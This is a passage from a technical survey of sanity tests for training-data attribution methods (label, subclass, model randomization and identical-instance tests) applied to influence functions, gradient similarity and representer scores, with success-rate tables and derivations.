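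The label test is therefore largely circular for Grad-Cos, because it checks whether two labels match and the score already contains a term that separates matching labels from different ones. This is less clear for deep networks, where the factorization holds only for the last layer. However, Hanawa and colleagues compared same-class and different-class training images for their CIFAR10 network and concluded that the residual cosine was essential there too. The near-perfect success rate of Grad-Cos is thus weak evidence that it finds good reasons for predictions.

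Using labels is still easier to defend here than in a filter added afterwards. An instance's label helps determine which way training pushes the parameters, so it makes sense for a score based on training to depend on it. The residual cosine did no better than about chance on the subclass test, so any success Grad-Cos has there must come from the rest of the gradient.

The test also tells us about scores that use the labels but still fail. Grad-Dot contains the same residuals as Grad-Cos, so its failures show the effect of the gradient norms. The influence function can fail for another reason. In Koh and Liang's two-class formula, the inputs enter as $x_q^\top H^{-1} x$, which can be negative even when no pixel value is. When it is negative, a training instance with the predicted label gets a negative score. The negative score may be correct, as with the handwritten 7 that made their model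 less sure of another 7.

### Dividing out the norm

The obvious fix is to replace the dot product with a cosine, which turns Grad-Dot into Grad-Cos and the influence function into relative influence. Hanawa and colleagues also applied the same change to the Fisher kernel. The table gives label-test success rates before and after the change.

| Model | Fisher kernel | Influence function | Grad-Dot |
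|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.10 → 0.92 | 0.09 → 0.82 | 0.30 → 0.99 |
| AGNews network | 0.32 → 0.95 | 0.24 → 1.00 | 0.76 → 1.00 |
| CIFAR10 network | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.71 → 0.99 |
| CIFAR10 logistic regression | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

They also tried the negative squared distance between the feature vectors, which penalizes long vectors because they lie far from most others. It helped nearly as much, raising the Fisher kernel to 0.82 on the CIFAR10 network. But it raised the influence function only to 0.14.

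One possible reason the influence function stays close to the chance level of 0.10 on CIFAR10 is that $H^{-1/2}$ changes the directions of the gradients as well as their lengths. It stretches the gradients along the directions in which the loss curves least, and these may carry little information about the class. The norms can't explain the result, because the cosine removes them. Non-convexity can't be the whole explanation either, since the influence function does no better on logistic regression, which has a convex loss.

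The logistic regression result also raises doubts about how the scores were calculated. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020), which introduced relative influence, shows that the Fisher matrix is an average of the loss's second derivatives, weighted by the model's predictions. In softmax regression these derivatives don't depend on the label, so the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian. The repaired Fisher kernel and relative influence should then give the same ranking, yet they score 0.99 and 0.13. The difference must come from the version of the Fisher matrix or the numerical methods.

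One such numerical choice is damping, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian before it is inverted. With very heavy damping, relative influence becomes Grad-Cos, so the amount of damping could matter a great deal. Barshan and colleagues used a damping coefficient of 0.1 on a CIFAR10 network similar in size and accuracy to the one in the table, and for a test image of a dog, relative influence returned visually similar dogs. Individual examples don't establish a success rate, but these suggest that the success rate of 0.12 may not be typical of the method.

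Small gradient norms can also lower the rank of the right instances, even when no outlier takes their place. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trained networks to separate frogs from a mixed class of airplanes and handwritten zeros. The training set contained 150 zeros and 10,000 other images. For a test image of a zero, a good method should rank those 150 highly, but existing methods consistently failed to do so. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute such failures to a "low-loss penalty", in which instances the model fits confidently have small gradients and therefore low scores. Renormalizing the gradients improved their measure of how well a method finds the zeros by up to 25 times.

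A gradient's norm depends on more than the loss. When researchers choose fine-tuning examples for language models, long answers can dominate the selection because of their gradient norms. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes a selection method that uses cosine similarity to prevent this.

### Outliers that explain many unrelated queries

Barshan and colleagues arrived at relative influence by limiting how much an instance may affect the model as a whole. Write $I(q,i)$ for the influence function's score. Changing the weight of instance $i$ by $\epsilon$ changes the query's loss by about $\epsilon\, I(q,i)$ in size. The expected squared change in loss across the data is about $\epsilon^2 I(i,i)$, where $I(i,i)$ is the instance's self-influence. Capping this at $\delta^2$ means that $\epsilon$ can be at most $\delta / \sqrt{I(i,i)}$. The largest allowed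 effect on the query is then proportional to

$$\frac{|I(q,i)|}{\sqrt{I(i,i)}}.$$

An outlier that changes many predictions has a high self-influence and therefore a large denominator.

One experiment compared the influence function with relative influence on 10,000 test images from each of two datasets, recording the training instance that each score ranked as most supportive of each prediction. On handwritten digits, the influence function selected only 2,704 different training instances, and the model gave them a mean probability of 0.17. Relative influence selected 8,776, with a mean probability of 0.94. On CIFAR10, the influence function selected 2,279 instances with a mean probability of 0.43, and relative influence selected 8,336 with a mean probability of 0.93. The influence function was returning the same poorly fitted instances for many queries.

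The label test can miss this problem. Barshan and colleagues tested a network that classified surnames by language and correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. To explain that prediction, the influence function returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". Relative influence returned names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tsayukov". All of these names have the label Russian, so both explanations pass the label test, although only the second set resembles the query.

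Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, found a similar pattern in a classifier of dogs and fish. The training images that appeared most often in explanations usually had a high loss, and some were hard for people to classify. With two images per explanation, the average overlap between explanations of different queries was 0.14 for the influence function and 0.02 for relative influence. Overlap is the number of images two explanations share, divided by the number of distinct images in the two combined. The images returned by relative influence were also more similar to the queries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for the influence function.

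### What suppressing outliers costs

The norm helps estimate whether a prediction would differ without an instance. When Koh and Liang dropped the training-loss term from their formula, it overestimated the influence of many points whose effect should have been close to zero. Removing a single well-fitted instance often changes little because the model would have predicted its label anyway.

To measure what is sacrificed by limiting outliers, Barshan and colleagues deleted the top-ranked instance for each of 100 test images and retrained a digit classifier. The query's loss rose by an average of 0.0106 (standard error 0.0023) when the influence function chose the instance, 0.0086 (standard error 0.0028) when relative influence did, and 0.0048 when the nearest neighbor was deleted. The difference between the first two may be due to chance. On this task, relative influence found instances that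 mattered about as much to the query, but deleting them moved the model's parameters only about a tenth as far.

Nematov and colleagues found that ranking outliers lower did much more harm when the outliers were relevant to the query. They planted labeling rules in a dataset of text messages, such as labeling every French message "spam", and checked that the classifier had learned them. For a French query, a good explanation should consist of French messages, including any exceptions to the rule. Between 76% and 82% of the influence function's examples met the rule's condition, depending on how many it returned, compared with only 20% to 30% for relative influence. They attribute the difference to the high losses of messages that follow or break an ambiguous rule, because relative influence ranks high-loss messages lower.

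The result shows that high loss alone is a poor reason to exclude an instance. However, the planted rules make high-loss instances the right answer by design, so the result doesn't show how often they are the right answer in ordinary data. *AIDE*, by Nematov and colleagues, instead keeps an outlier when it is close to the query. An ambiguous training message could then help explain a similar ambiguous message without appearing as an explanation for every other query.

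## Testing for subclass and for dependence on the model

An explainer that returns the same photograph of a cat for every "cat" prediction passes the label test, and so does one that compares raw pixels without using the model. Hanawa and colleagues also ran a subclass test, which can expose the fixed photograph, and a model randomization test, which can expose the pixel comparison.

### One explanation for a whole class

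At least one published method comes close to returning the same training instances whatever the query. *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) applied the representer score to an image classifier trained on CIFAR10. For four test images with the same predicted class, the score returned the same three training images in the same order. It also returned the same three training reviews for two unrelated positive film reviews. These are only examples, but the paper also found that, in a task of telling horses from cars, the ranking was strongly correlated with a term that doesn't involve the query.

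The formula shows how this can happen. The representer score is $\alpha_i \langle f_q, f_i \rangle$, where $f$ stands for last-layer features. Suppose the network gives all queries of one predicted class nearly the same features, so that $f_q = m + d_q$, where $m$ is the class average and $d_q$ is a small deviation. Then

$$\alpha_i \langle f_q, f_i \rangle = \alpha_i \langle m, f_i \rangle + \alpha_i \langle d_q, f_i \rangle.$$

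The first term is the same for every query in the class. If it varies much more between training instances than the second term does, it determines the ranking. It is largest for instances with a large weight $\alpha_i$, which the model fits badly, so a few of these instances then rank highest for every query in the class.

The label test can't detect this. The weight $\alpha_i$ is positive for instances with the predicted label and negative for all others, so if the last-layer features have no negative entries, which is common in image networks, every instance with the predicted label ranks above the rest. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the score, presents its ability to reflect the class of each training image as an advantage over Euclidean distance. By contrast, the influence function's lists differed from query to query, but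 its top result for one of the two positive reviews was a negative review, which would fail the label test.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, 2023) describe many scores as a combination of global importance, which doesn't depend on the query, and local similarity to the query. They show that only scores of this form satisfy a set of natural axioms, so including global importance isn't a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when it outweighs similarity. Sui and colleagues tried to correct this by adding second-derivative information to the weights. Their version gave the four test images different lists, though two images still had the same top result.

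### How the subclass test works

The subclass test checks whether an explanation is more specific than the label. The researchers take a dataset with several classes and assign each class at random to one of two groups. Group A might contain cats, ships, frogs, trucks and deer, and group B everything else. They then train the model on the group labels alone, so it never sees the label "cat". Writing $s(z)$ for an instance's original class, the explanation $\bar z$ passes if

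$$s(\bar z) = s(z_q).$$

The explanation for a test image of a cat must therefore be a training image of a cat, and a frog from the same group doesn't count. The test uses only queries that the model classifies correctly. If the model puts a cat in group B, a training image that supports this prediction can't be a cat, because all the cats are in group A.

Hanawa and colleagues consider the objection that a frog could be a reasonable explanation for why a cat is an animal, since both have eyes. They reply that not every user will have the same taxonomy in mind, so only an instance of the same subclass will convince everyone. They chose random groups so that the results wouldn't favor a score that suits one taxonomy. Random groups also make the objection much weaker, because a cat and a frog no longer share a meaningful category.

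The chance level is higher than it looks. Suppose an explainer always finds the right group but picks at random within it. With $C$ equally common classes, of which $k_g$ are in group $g$, it passes with probability

$$\sum_{g} \frac{k_g}{C} \cdot \frac{1}{k_g} = \frac{2}{C},$$

however unequal the groups are. This is 0.2 for ten classes, or five subclasses per group, but 0.5 for four classes. An explainer that returns one fixed image per group also scores $2/C$, because each image matches the queries of just one class. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) gives the chance level as $1/C$, which is correct for an explainer that picks from the whole training set but too low for judging whether a score distinguishes subclasses.

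The table shows the success rates on the seven neural networks, then the averages over all the models on which the researchers tried each score.

| Network (original classes) | Right group only | Grad-Cos | Cosine, all layers | Cosine, last layer | Cosine, raw input | Grad-Dot | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR10, small network (10) | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
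| CIFAR10, MobileNetV2 (10) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.20 | – |
| Segment (7) | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| TREC (6) | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| AGNews (4) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Vehicle (4) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Average, all models tried | 0.32–0.34 | 0.753 | 0.738 | 0.636 | 0.621 | 0.403 | 0.309 |

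The influence function's average of 0.309 is lower than an explainer would score by finding the right group and guessing within it. Grad-Dot's 0.403 is only slightly higher than that guessing score, and on the two CIFAR10 networks Grad-Dot does little or no better than guessing.

Grad-Cos has the best average, but that average includes six logistic regressions, to which all-layer cosine does not apply because they have no hidden layers. On the seven neural networks alone, Grad-Cos averages 0.72 and all-layer cosine averages 0.74. The case for preferring Grad-Cos therefore depends partly on the model randomization test, which all-layer cosine fails.

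Even Grad-Cos usually fails the subclass test when all ten top-ranked instances must match. It passes on about 33% of queries on average, compared with 96% for the same version of the label test. On the small CIFAR10 network, it passes the subclass test on about 1% of queries.

### Whether the model still represents the subclasses

The subclass test assumes that a model trained on two groups still distinguishes the original classes internally. The training loss doesn't reward this directly, because it depends only on how much probability the model gives the right group. If the network's last layer represents cats and frogs the same way, a faithful explainer should treat them as interchangeable. It will then often fail the test because of what the model has learned.

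Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that any explanation would fail if the model didn't distinguish subclasses. But an explainer that compares raw pixels could still pass, since it doesn't depend on what the model learned. The test would then score that explainer above ones that are faithful to the model.

To check the assumption, they plotted the hidden-layer features of each network using UMAP, which compresses long vectors into two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbors together. The subclasses formed relatively clear clusters for MNIST and TREC, but only vague ones for CIFAR10 and AGNews. They concluded that the models capture subclasses, though perhaps imperfectly.

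This evidence is weaker than it seems because the plots combine all the hidden layers. Early layers can preserve much of the input, so some of the clustering may already exist in the raw inputs, and plotting those would show how much. The combined plots also don't show whether the last layer, which some of the scores use, keeps the subclasses apart.

The success rates suggest that the last layer often doesn't retain information about the subclass. Across the seven neural networks, last-layer cosine averages 0.89 on the label test, compared with 0.61 for raw-input cosine, but both average about 0.64 on the subclass test. On the subclass test with MobileNetV2, cosine similarity scores 0.32 with the last layer and 0.71 with all layers, so the earlier layers seem to contain subclass information that the last one has mostly lost. A low subclass score for last-layer cosine may therefore accurately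 reflect what that layer contains.

Logistic regression is an even clearer case. With two groups, it reduces each input to a single number, the difference between the two outputs, and has no hidden features in which subclasses could form clusters. Yet Grad-Cos scores 0.98 on the MNIST logistic regression. With two groups and pixel inputs, Grad-Cos is equivalent to raw-input cosine within the predicted group. Raw-input cosine alone scores 0.96, so almost all of Grad-Cos's success comes from the pixels.

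Grouping classes at random makes it more plausible that the model represents the subclasses than it would be in ordinary use. A network that must group cats, ships and frogs can't rely on a feature they all share, so it probably has to learn something about each class. A network trained to separate animals from vehicles could rely on fur and metal, and might not need to distinguish cats from deer. Good results with random groups therefore don't show that a model trained on a natural category represents its subclasses.

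A more direct check would be to freeze the trained network and train a simple classifier to predict the original class from its features. If this classifier does no better than it could by knowing only the group, a low subclass score is little evidence against the explainer. The classifier should use the same features as the explainer, since one layer may preserve a distinction that another loses.

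### Comparing a trained model with an untrained one

Raw-input distance ignores the model, yet for the MNIST network it passes the label test and the subclass test on 93% of queries each, so neither test can rule out an explainer that ignores the model. The model randomization test checks for this by comparing an explainer's rankings for a trained model with its rankings for a model with random weights. The two should differ if the explainer reflects how a model works.

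For each query, Hanawa and colleagues calculate the relevance scores of all $N$ training instances under both models and compare the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. If instance $i$ moves by $d_i$ places between the rankings and there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}.$$

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Passing the test requires a correlation close to zero. The table gives average correlations for the small neural networks and the researchers' overall verdicts.

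| Score | MNIST | CIFAR10 | TREC | AGNews | Vehicle | Segment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any raw-input score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Fail |
| Cosine, all layers | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.77 | Fail |
| Dot, last layer | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Fail |
| L2, last layer | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 | Pass |
| Cosine, last layer | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.09 | 0.60 | Pass |
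| Influence function | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 | Pass |
| Grad-Dot | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Pass |
| Grad-Cos | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Pass |

The raw-input scores necessarily fail because they don't depend on the model. All five gradient-based scores, including relative influence and the Fisher kernel, stay close to zero on every model.

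The verdicts on the hidden-layer scores depend on a loose pass mark. Hanawa and colleagues failed a score if its correlation exceeded 0.7 on any dataset, so last-layer L2 and cosine passed despite correlations of 0.62 and 0.60 on Segment. They also give a 95% interval for unrelated rankings, from −0.088 to 0.088. If a score had to stay inside that interval, last-layer L2 would pass on only three of the seven neural networks. The last-layer scores therefore depend on the model to some extent, but on Segment much of the ranking was already there before training.

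### Why the correlation can mislead

An explainer can depend on the model and still show a high correlation. An untrained network may keep similar inputs close together. If the trained network does the same, a faithful similarity score should give similar rankings for both networks. This could explain the result on Segment, where even raw-input similarity finds the right label on about 90% of queries.

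Researchers working on saliency maps have faced a similar problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes a network's layers cumulatively and compares the maps at each stage. It omits one common similarity measure, citing earlier evidence that input structure and activation scales survive this kind of randomization and can keep similarity scores high. Randomizing in stages could also show which layers a ranking of training instances depends on. Hanawa and colleagues compared only the trained network and a fully random one.

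Another weakness is that the correlation covers the whole training set, whereas a user sees only the top few instances. If the bottom ten images in a ranking of 5,500 moved to the top, the user would see ten different images, but the correlation between the old and new rankings would still be 0.99. The overlap between the top-ranked instances would better reflect what the user sees.

A low average correlation can be misleading too, because it can hide strong correlations on individual queries. In a two-class linear model, Grad-Cos equals $\cos(x_q, x_i)$ when the instance has the predicted label and $-\cos(x_q, x_i)$ when it doesn't. The correlation between the trained and untrained models' rankings is therefore 1 when they predict the same label for the query and −1 when they predict different labels, since every score then changes sign. If the models agree on half of the queries, the average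 is zero and Grad-Cos passes the test, even though the trained model affects the scores only through its predicted label.

This calculation assumes each model supplies its own label for the query. If both rankings used the trained model's label, every correlation would be 1 and Grad-Cos would fail. Researchers could expose the problem by reporting correlations separately for queries where the two models agree.

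An explainer designed to pass the other tests can exploit the loose pass mark in a similar way. Suppose it ranks all the training images with the predicted label first, then sorts the images within each group by pixel similarity. It always passes the label test and should do well on the subclass test wherever pixels identify the subclass. If classes are equally common, pixel similarity is unrelated to class, and the untrained model agrees with the trained one only by chance, the average correlation is roughly 0.67 with ten classes and 0.39 with four. Both are below 0.7, so an explainer that uses nothing from the model but its predicted label could pass all three tests.

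A score can also depend on a slightly different model from the one it is meant to explain. The representer score needs a last layer trained with an L2 penalty, so applying it to an ordinary network means refitting that layer. Sui and colleagues tried four penalty strengths on one test image and got three different top explanations. Replacing the trained network with an untrained one wouldn't show whether an explanation reflects the original network or the refitted one.

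### Useful scores from untrained networks

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* reports that scores from an untrained network can contain useful information for explaining a trained one, although the reasoning behind model randomization suggests they should be of little use. The researchers calculated influence function, TracIn, representer point and TRAK scores on randomly initialized models. TRAK is a gradient-based score that compresses gradients with random projections and averages over several models. The models were a logistic regression and a small neural network for handwritten digits, and a larger network for telling cats from dogs.

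One test trained models on random subsets of the data and checked whether the scores predicted how the models' outputs would vary. The other checked whether the scores could identify flipped labels. TRAK clearly beat the random baseline on both tests, and it improved as the researchers averaged over more untrained models. The influence function and TracIn beat the baseline by less, while representer points performed close to random. The proposed reason is that gradients from an untrained network still point in directions that reduce the loss, so they contain some information about which instances will help.

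This doesn't contradict the low correlations that Hanawa and colleagues found. Suppose the trained network's scores correlate at 0.3 with the true effects of the training instances, the untrained network's scores correlate at 0.2, and their errors are independent. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then only $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, so the method easily passes the randomization test even though both sets contain information about the true effects.

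The result weakens the case for requiring a correlation of exactly zero. Some relationships between training instances and queries should hold for almost any reasonable model. For example, a near-duplicate of the query is likely to be relevant both before and after training. If a method gets better at finding such instances on both the untrained and trained networks, its two rankings will become more alike, and it will do worse on a strict randomization test.

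It is less clear how much the scores computed on an untrained network depend on the particular model. Their gradients use the training labels, and adding instances of a class tends to make a model more likely to predict that class. Some of their success could therefore come from matching labels, which a random baseline doesn't control for. The near-random result for representer points is some evidence against this, because that score also uses the labels. But it assumes a fully trained last layer, so it might fail on an untrained network for other reasons.

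The subset test also doesn't measure faithfulness to one trained network, because it compares the scores with the behavior of many newly trained models of the same design. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* identifies this as a limitation. In another experiment, the paper uses TRAK scores from substitute models to predict the behavior of a ResNet-9 network. The correlation with the real outputs was 0.32 for a substitute with the same design, 0.21 for a similar network with only 1.5% as many parameters, and 0.05 for logistic regression. Training the same-design substitute to imitate the original network's outputs raised the correlation only to 0.33. The scores seem to depend heavily on the type of network and the data, and much less on the exact predictions of one trained model.

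A more informative test would require a score to predict the trained model's behavior better when calculated on that model than on an untrained one. The two rankings could overlap, but the trained parameters would have to contribute something. Even a strong method might not pass. The researchers calculated TRAK scores for GPT-2, a language model, before and after fine-tuning it on a set of Wikipedia articles. The scores' correlation with the behavior of fine-tuned models was 0.18 when calculated before fine-tuning and 0.16 when calculated afterwards. GPT-2 had already learned from other text, so this isn't a comparison with a random network, but fine-tuning on the articles didn't improve the scores.

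## Testing whether a training instance is returned as its own explanation

In the instance test, the query is itself a training instance. If the model correctly classifies a training photograph as "cat", the method must rank this photograph above every other one. Formally, for every training instance $z_i$ whose predicted label $\hat y_i$ equals its recorded label $y_i$,

$$\arg\max_{z_j} R(z_i, z_j) = z_i.$$

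A random explainer finds the right instance with probability only $1/N$, or about 0.0002 with 5,500 training images.

### Where the test comes from

Zhang and colleagues correctly credit "label and instance consistency" to Hanawa and colleagues, but the credit refers to the first version of the paper, from June 2020. In that version, Hanawa and colleagues define an "Identical Instance Test" and present it and the label test as the two checks that every valid score should pass. In the published version, they keep the label test but replace the instance test with model randomization.

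The first version justifies the test with a hypothetical case in which the training set contains an exact copy of the query, labeled with the model's prediction. The model would then get the query right simply because it had been trained on the answer, so the copy must be the most relevant training instance.

Zhang and colleagues also credit Koh and Liang with using training instances to explain themselves, but Koh and Liang's procedure was different. They scored each e-mail's relevance as an explanation of itself and compared these scores across e-mails to find wrong labels. They didn't check whether an e-mail's score for itself was higher than the other e-mails' scores as explanations for it, which is what the instance test does.

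### Which scores can fail

L2 and cosine scores pass this test by construction, except when there are ties. The L2 score is minus the squared distance, so an instance scores 0 with itself, and any instance with different features scores below 0. The cosine score is at most 1, and an instance scores exactly 1 with itself. Two identical photographs tie under both scores. Under cosine, two texts also tie if their word counts are in the same proportions, such as "good film" and "good film good film".

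Passing is therefore not evidence that an L2 or cosine score is a good explanation method, but failing can reveal a programming error. If a cosine score fails without a tie for the highest score, the code may be processing the query differently from the stored instance, for example by cropping images at random.

A dot-product score can fail, but only if another instance has a longer feature vector. Write $\phi_i$ for the feature vector of $z_i$, whose score for itself is $\lVert \phi_i \rVert^2$. Suppose $z_j$ scores higher. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so

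$$\lVert \phi_i \rVert^2 < \langle \phi_i, \phi_j \rangle \leq \lVert \phi_i \rVert \, \lVert \phi_j \rVert.$$

Dividing by $\lVert \phi_i \rVert$ gives $\lVert \phi_i \rVert < \lVert \phi_j \rVert$. The instance with the longest vector therefore always passes, apart from ties, and every instance would pass if all the vectors had the same length. A longer vector must also point in a direction similar to $\phi_i$, since $z_j$ scores higher than $z_i$ only if $\lVert \phi_j \rVert \cos(\phi_i, \phi_j) > \lVert \phi_i \rVert$.

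This covers the three scores already written as dot products (Grad-Dot, the Fisher kernel and the influence function). It also covers TracIn, which is a single dot product if the gradients from all the checkpoints are each multiplied by $\sqrt{\eta_t}$ and joined into one vector. The representer score multiplies the dot product by a weight for the training instance, so an instance with a short feature vector can still get the highest score if its weight is large.

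The two cats from the three-class example show how Grad-Dot fails, if both are now training images with the label "cat". Cat A is the well-fitted one, with the residual $(-0.1, 0.05, 0.05)$, and cat B is the former query, with the residual $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. If all the input products equal 1, the Grad-Dot scores are:

| Query | Score of cat A as the explanation | Score of cat B as the explanation |
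|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Cat B | 0.045 | 0.140 |

Cat B passes the test, but cat A fails because B scores three times as high. If B's norm is three times A's, B scores higher whenever the cosine between them is above one third, so the two don't have to be very similar. Grad-Cos gives A a score of 1 for itself and 0.98 for B, so A passes.

Hanawa and colleagues ran the test on nine models in the same way as the label test, but with correctly classified training instances as queries. Besides MNIST, CIFAR10 and TREC, they used Customer Feedback, a multilingual set of sentences in six categories such as "comment" and "request". Every L2 and cosine score passed on every query, including Grad-Cos and the versions based on raw inputs. The Fisher kernel's success rate was 0.00 on every model they tried it on. The table gives the other dot-product scores.

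| Model | Influence function | Grad-Dot | Dot, raw input | Dot, last layer | Dot, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.28 | – | – |
| CIFAR10, MobileNetV2 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR10, small network | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR10, logistic regression | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
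| TREC, small network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| TREC, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Customer Feedback, small network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Customer Feedback, logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.32 | – | – |

None of these scores reached the pass mark of 0.5 on every dataset. The perfect result for all-layer features on MobileNetV2 shows that a dot product can pass. This would happen if the joined vectors were of similar length.

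A method can pass the label test and fail the instance test, or the reverse. On the CIFAR10 logistic regression, Grad-Dot nearly always returned an image with the predicted label but almost never the query image itself. Raw-pixel distance always returned the query image itself, but for test images it returned an image with the predicted label only about a quarter of the time.

The influence function did much better than Grad-Dot on logistic regression, probably because of the inverse Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to a removal. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little. If an e-mail contains a rare word, few other e-mails share the direction for that word, so the extra weight mostly raises the e-mail's score for itself. However, the Fisher kernel never passed, even on logistic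 regression, where it should match the influence function. As with the label test, numerical choices may be part of the reason.

### Training instances that the model gets wrong

The instance test leaves out misclassified training instances because they would make it conflict with the label test. Suppose a training photograph is labeled "dog" but the model predicts "cat". When the photograph is used as a query, its label is the model's prediction, "cat", while the stored copy is still labeled "dog". Returning the stored copy would pass the instance test but fail the label test, so no method could pass both on this photograph. Hanawa and colleagues say that a method should instead return the instances that misled the model.

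Scores that compare only inputs or hidden features ignore labels, so their L2 and cosine versions return a training photograph as its own explanation. A user who asks why the model predicted "cat" for a training photograph labeled "dog" gets back the same photograph with its "dog" label.

Gradient scores behave differently because the two copies have different gradients. In a linear model with predicted probabilities $p$, the residual is $p - e_{\hat y}$ for the query and $p - e_y$ for the stored copy. Their dot product is

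$$\langle p - e_{\hat y},\, p - e_y \rangle = \lVert p \rVert^2 - p_{\hat y} - p_y \leq -p_y < 0,$$

because $\lVert p \rVert^2$ can't exceed the largest probability, $p_{\hat y}$. For example, if the probabilities for cat, dog and horse are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is $0.46 - 0.6 - 0.3 = -0.44$. Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos therefore both give the photograph a negative score for itself. With two classes, the same is true for any network, and for the influence function if the Hessian is positive definite.

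The negative score makes sense because training on this photograph pushed the model towards "dog". Without it, the model would probably have been even more confident in "cat", so the exemption is reasonable. But it leaves out the cases that matter most to someone debugging a model. It may also have excluded most of the CIFAR10 training images, since the logistic regression misclassified most test images and may have done little better on the training images.

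### How the self-explanation axiom differs

Tsai and colleagues include a self-explanation axiom among the conditions they use to derive their general form for relevance scores. Write $\phi(x_i \to x)$ for the score of training instance $x_i$ in explaining the prediction on $x$. The axiom requires that

$$\phi(x_i \to x_i) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(x_i \to x) = 0 \text{ for every } x.$$

Under this axiom, a training instance that has no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other prediction. In the table of scores, if a diagonal entry is zero, the whole column must be zero. The axiom applies only to instances whose score for themselves is zero, and it does not compare one training instance with another.

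A method can satisfy the axiom and fail the instance test, or the reverse. Grad-Dot almost never passes the instance test, but it always satisfies the axiom, because an instance that scores zero for itself must have a zero gradient, whose dot product with any other gradient is also zero. L2 distance passes the instance test but violates the axiom, since every instance scores 0 for itself and negative for other queries. This violation is partly a matter of scale, because the axiom assumes that zero means "no effect", while for L2 it means "identical".

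Another of their axioms, irreducibility, requires the table of scores for any group of training instances to have a non-negative determinant. Tsai and colleagues give a condition that is enough to guarantee this, called diagonal dominance:

$$|\phi(x_i \to x_i)| > \sum_{j \neq i} |\phi(x_i \to x_j)|.$$

Diagonal dominance requires an instance's score for itself to be larger in magnitude than its scores for all the other training instances combined. If the scores are symmetric and each instance's score for itself is positive, diagonal dominance implies that every instance passes the instance test. But it is much stricter than the test. An image with a cosine of 0.5 to each of five others has a score of 1 for itself and a total of 2.5 for the others, so it violates diagonal dominance but passes the test.

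Without symmetry, diagonal dominance doesn't even guarantee passing the self-retrieval test. Suppose two instances have a similarity of 0.1 to each other and 1 to themselves, and their weights in a representer-style score are 0.1 and 2. The low-weight instance scores 0.1 as an explanation for itself and 0.01 for the other, while the high-weight instance scores 2 and 0.2, so both meet the condition. But when the low-weight instance is the query, the high-weight instance scores $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, which is higher than the low-weight instance's own score of 0.1.

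Every dot-product score satisfies irreducibility, which is a weaker condition than diagonal dominance. The determinant for cats A and B is $0.015 \times 0.14 - 0.045^2 = 0.000075$, which is positive even though A fails the instance test. Satisfying these axioms is therefore no evidence that a method will return an instance as its own explanation.

### Whether a faithful method should pass

The test is fair for claims about similarity, because nothing is more similar to a photograph than the photograph itself. It is much harder to defend for claims about training. In the example above, Grad-Dot is supposed to indicate how much one small training step on an image would lower the query's loss. A step on cat B would lower cat A's loss about three times as much as a step of the same size on A, because the model has more left to learn from B. Ranking B above A is therefore correct, even though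 it makes Grad-Dot fail the test.

The same can happen with exact leave-one-out effects. Suppose a model always predicts the mean of its six training values, which are 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 8. The mean is 2.5, so the squared loss on the 3 is 0.25. Deleting the 3 lowers the mean to 2.4 and raises this loss to 0.36. Deleting the 8 lowers the mean to 1.4 and raises the loss to 2.56. The prediction for the 3 depends far more on the 8 than on the 3 itself, so a method that computed deletion effects perfectly would fail the instance test here.

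Redundant training data makes such failures more likely. Deleting one of hundreds of similar cat images barely changes the model's loss on that image, and deleting a single unusual cat image elsewhere in the data may change it more.

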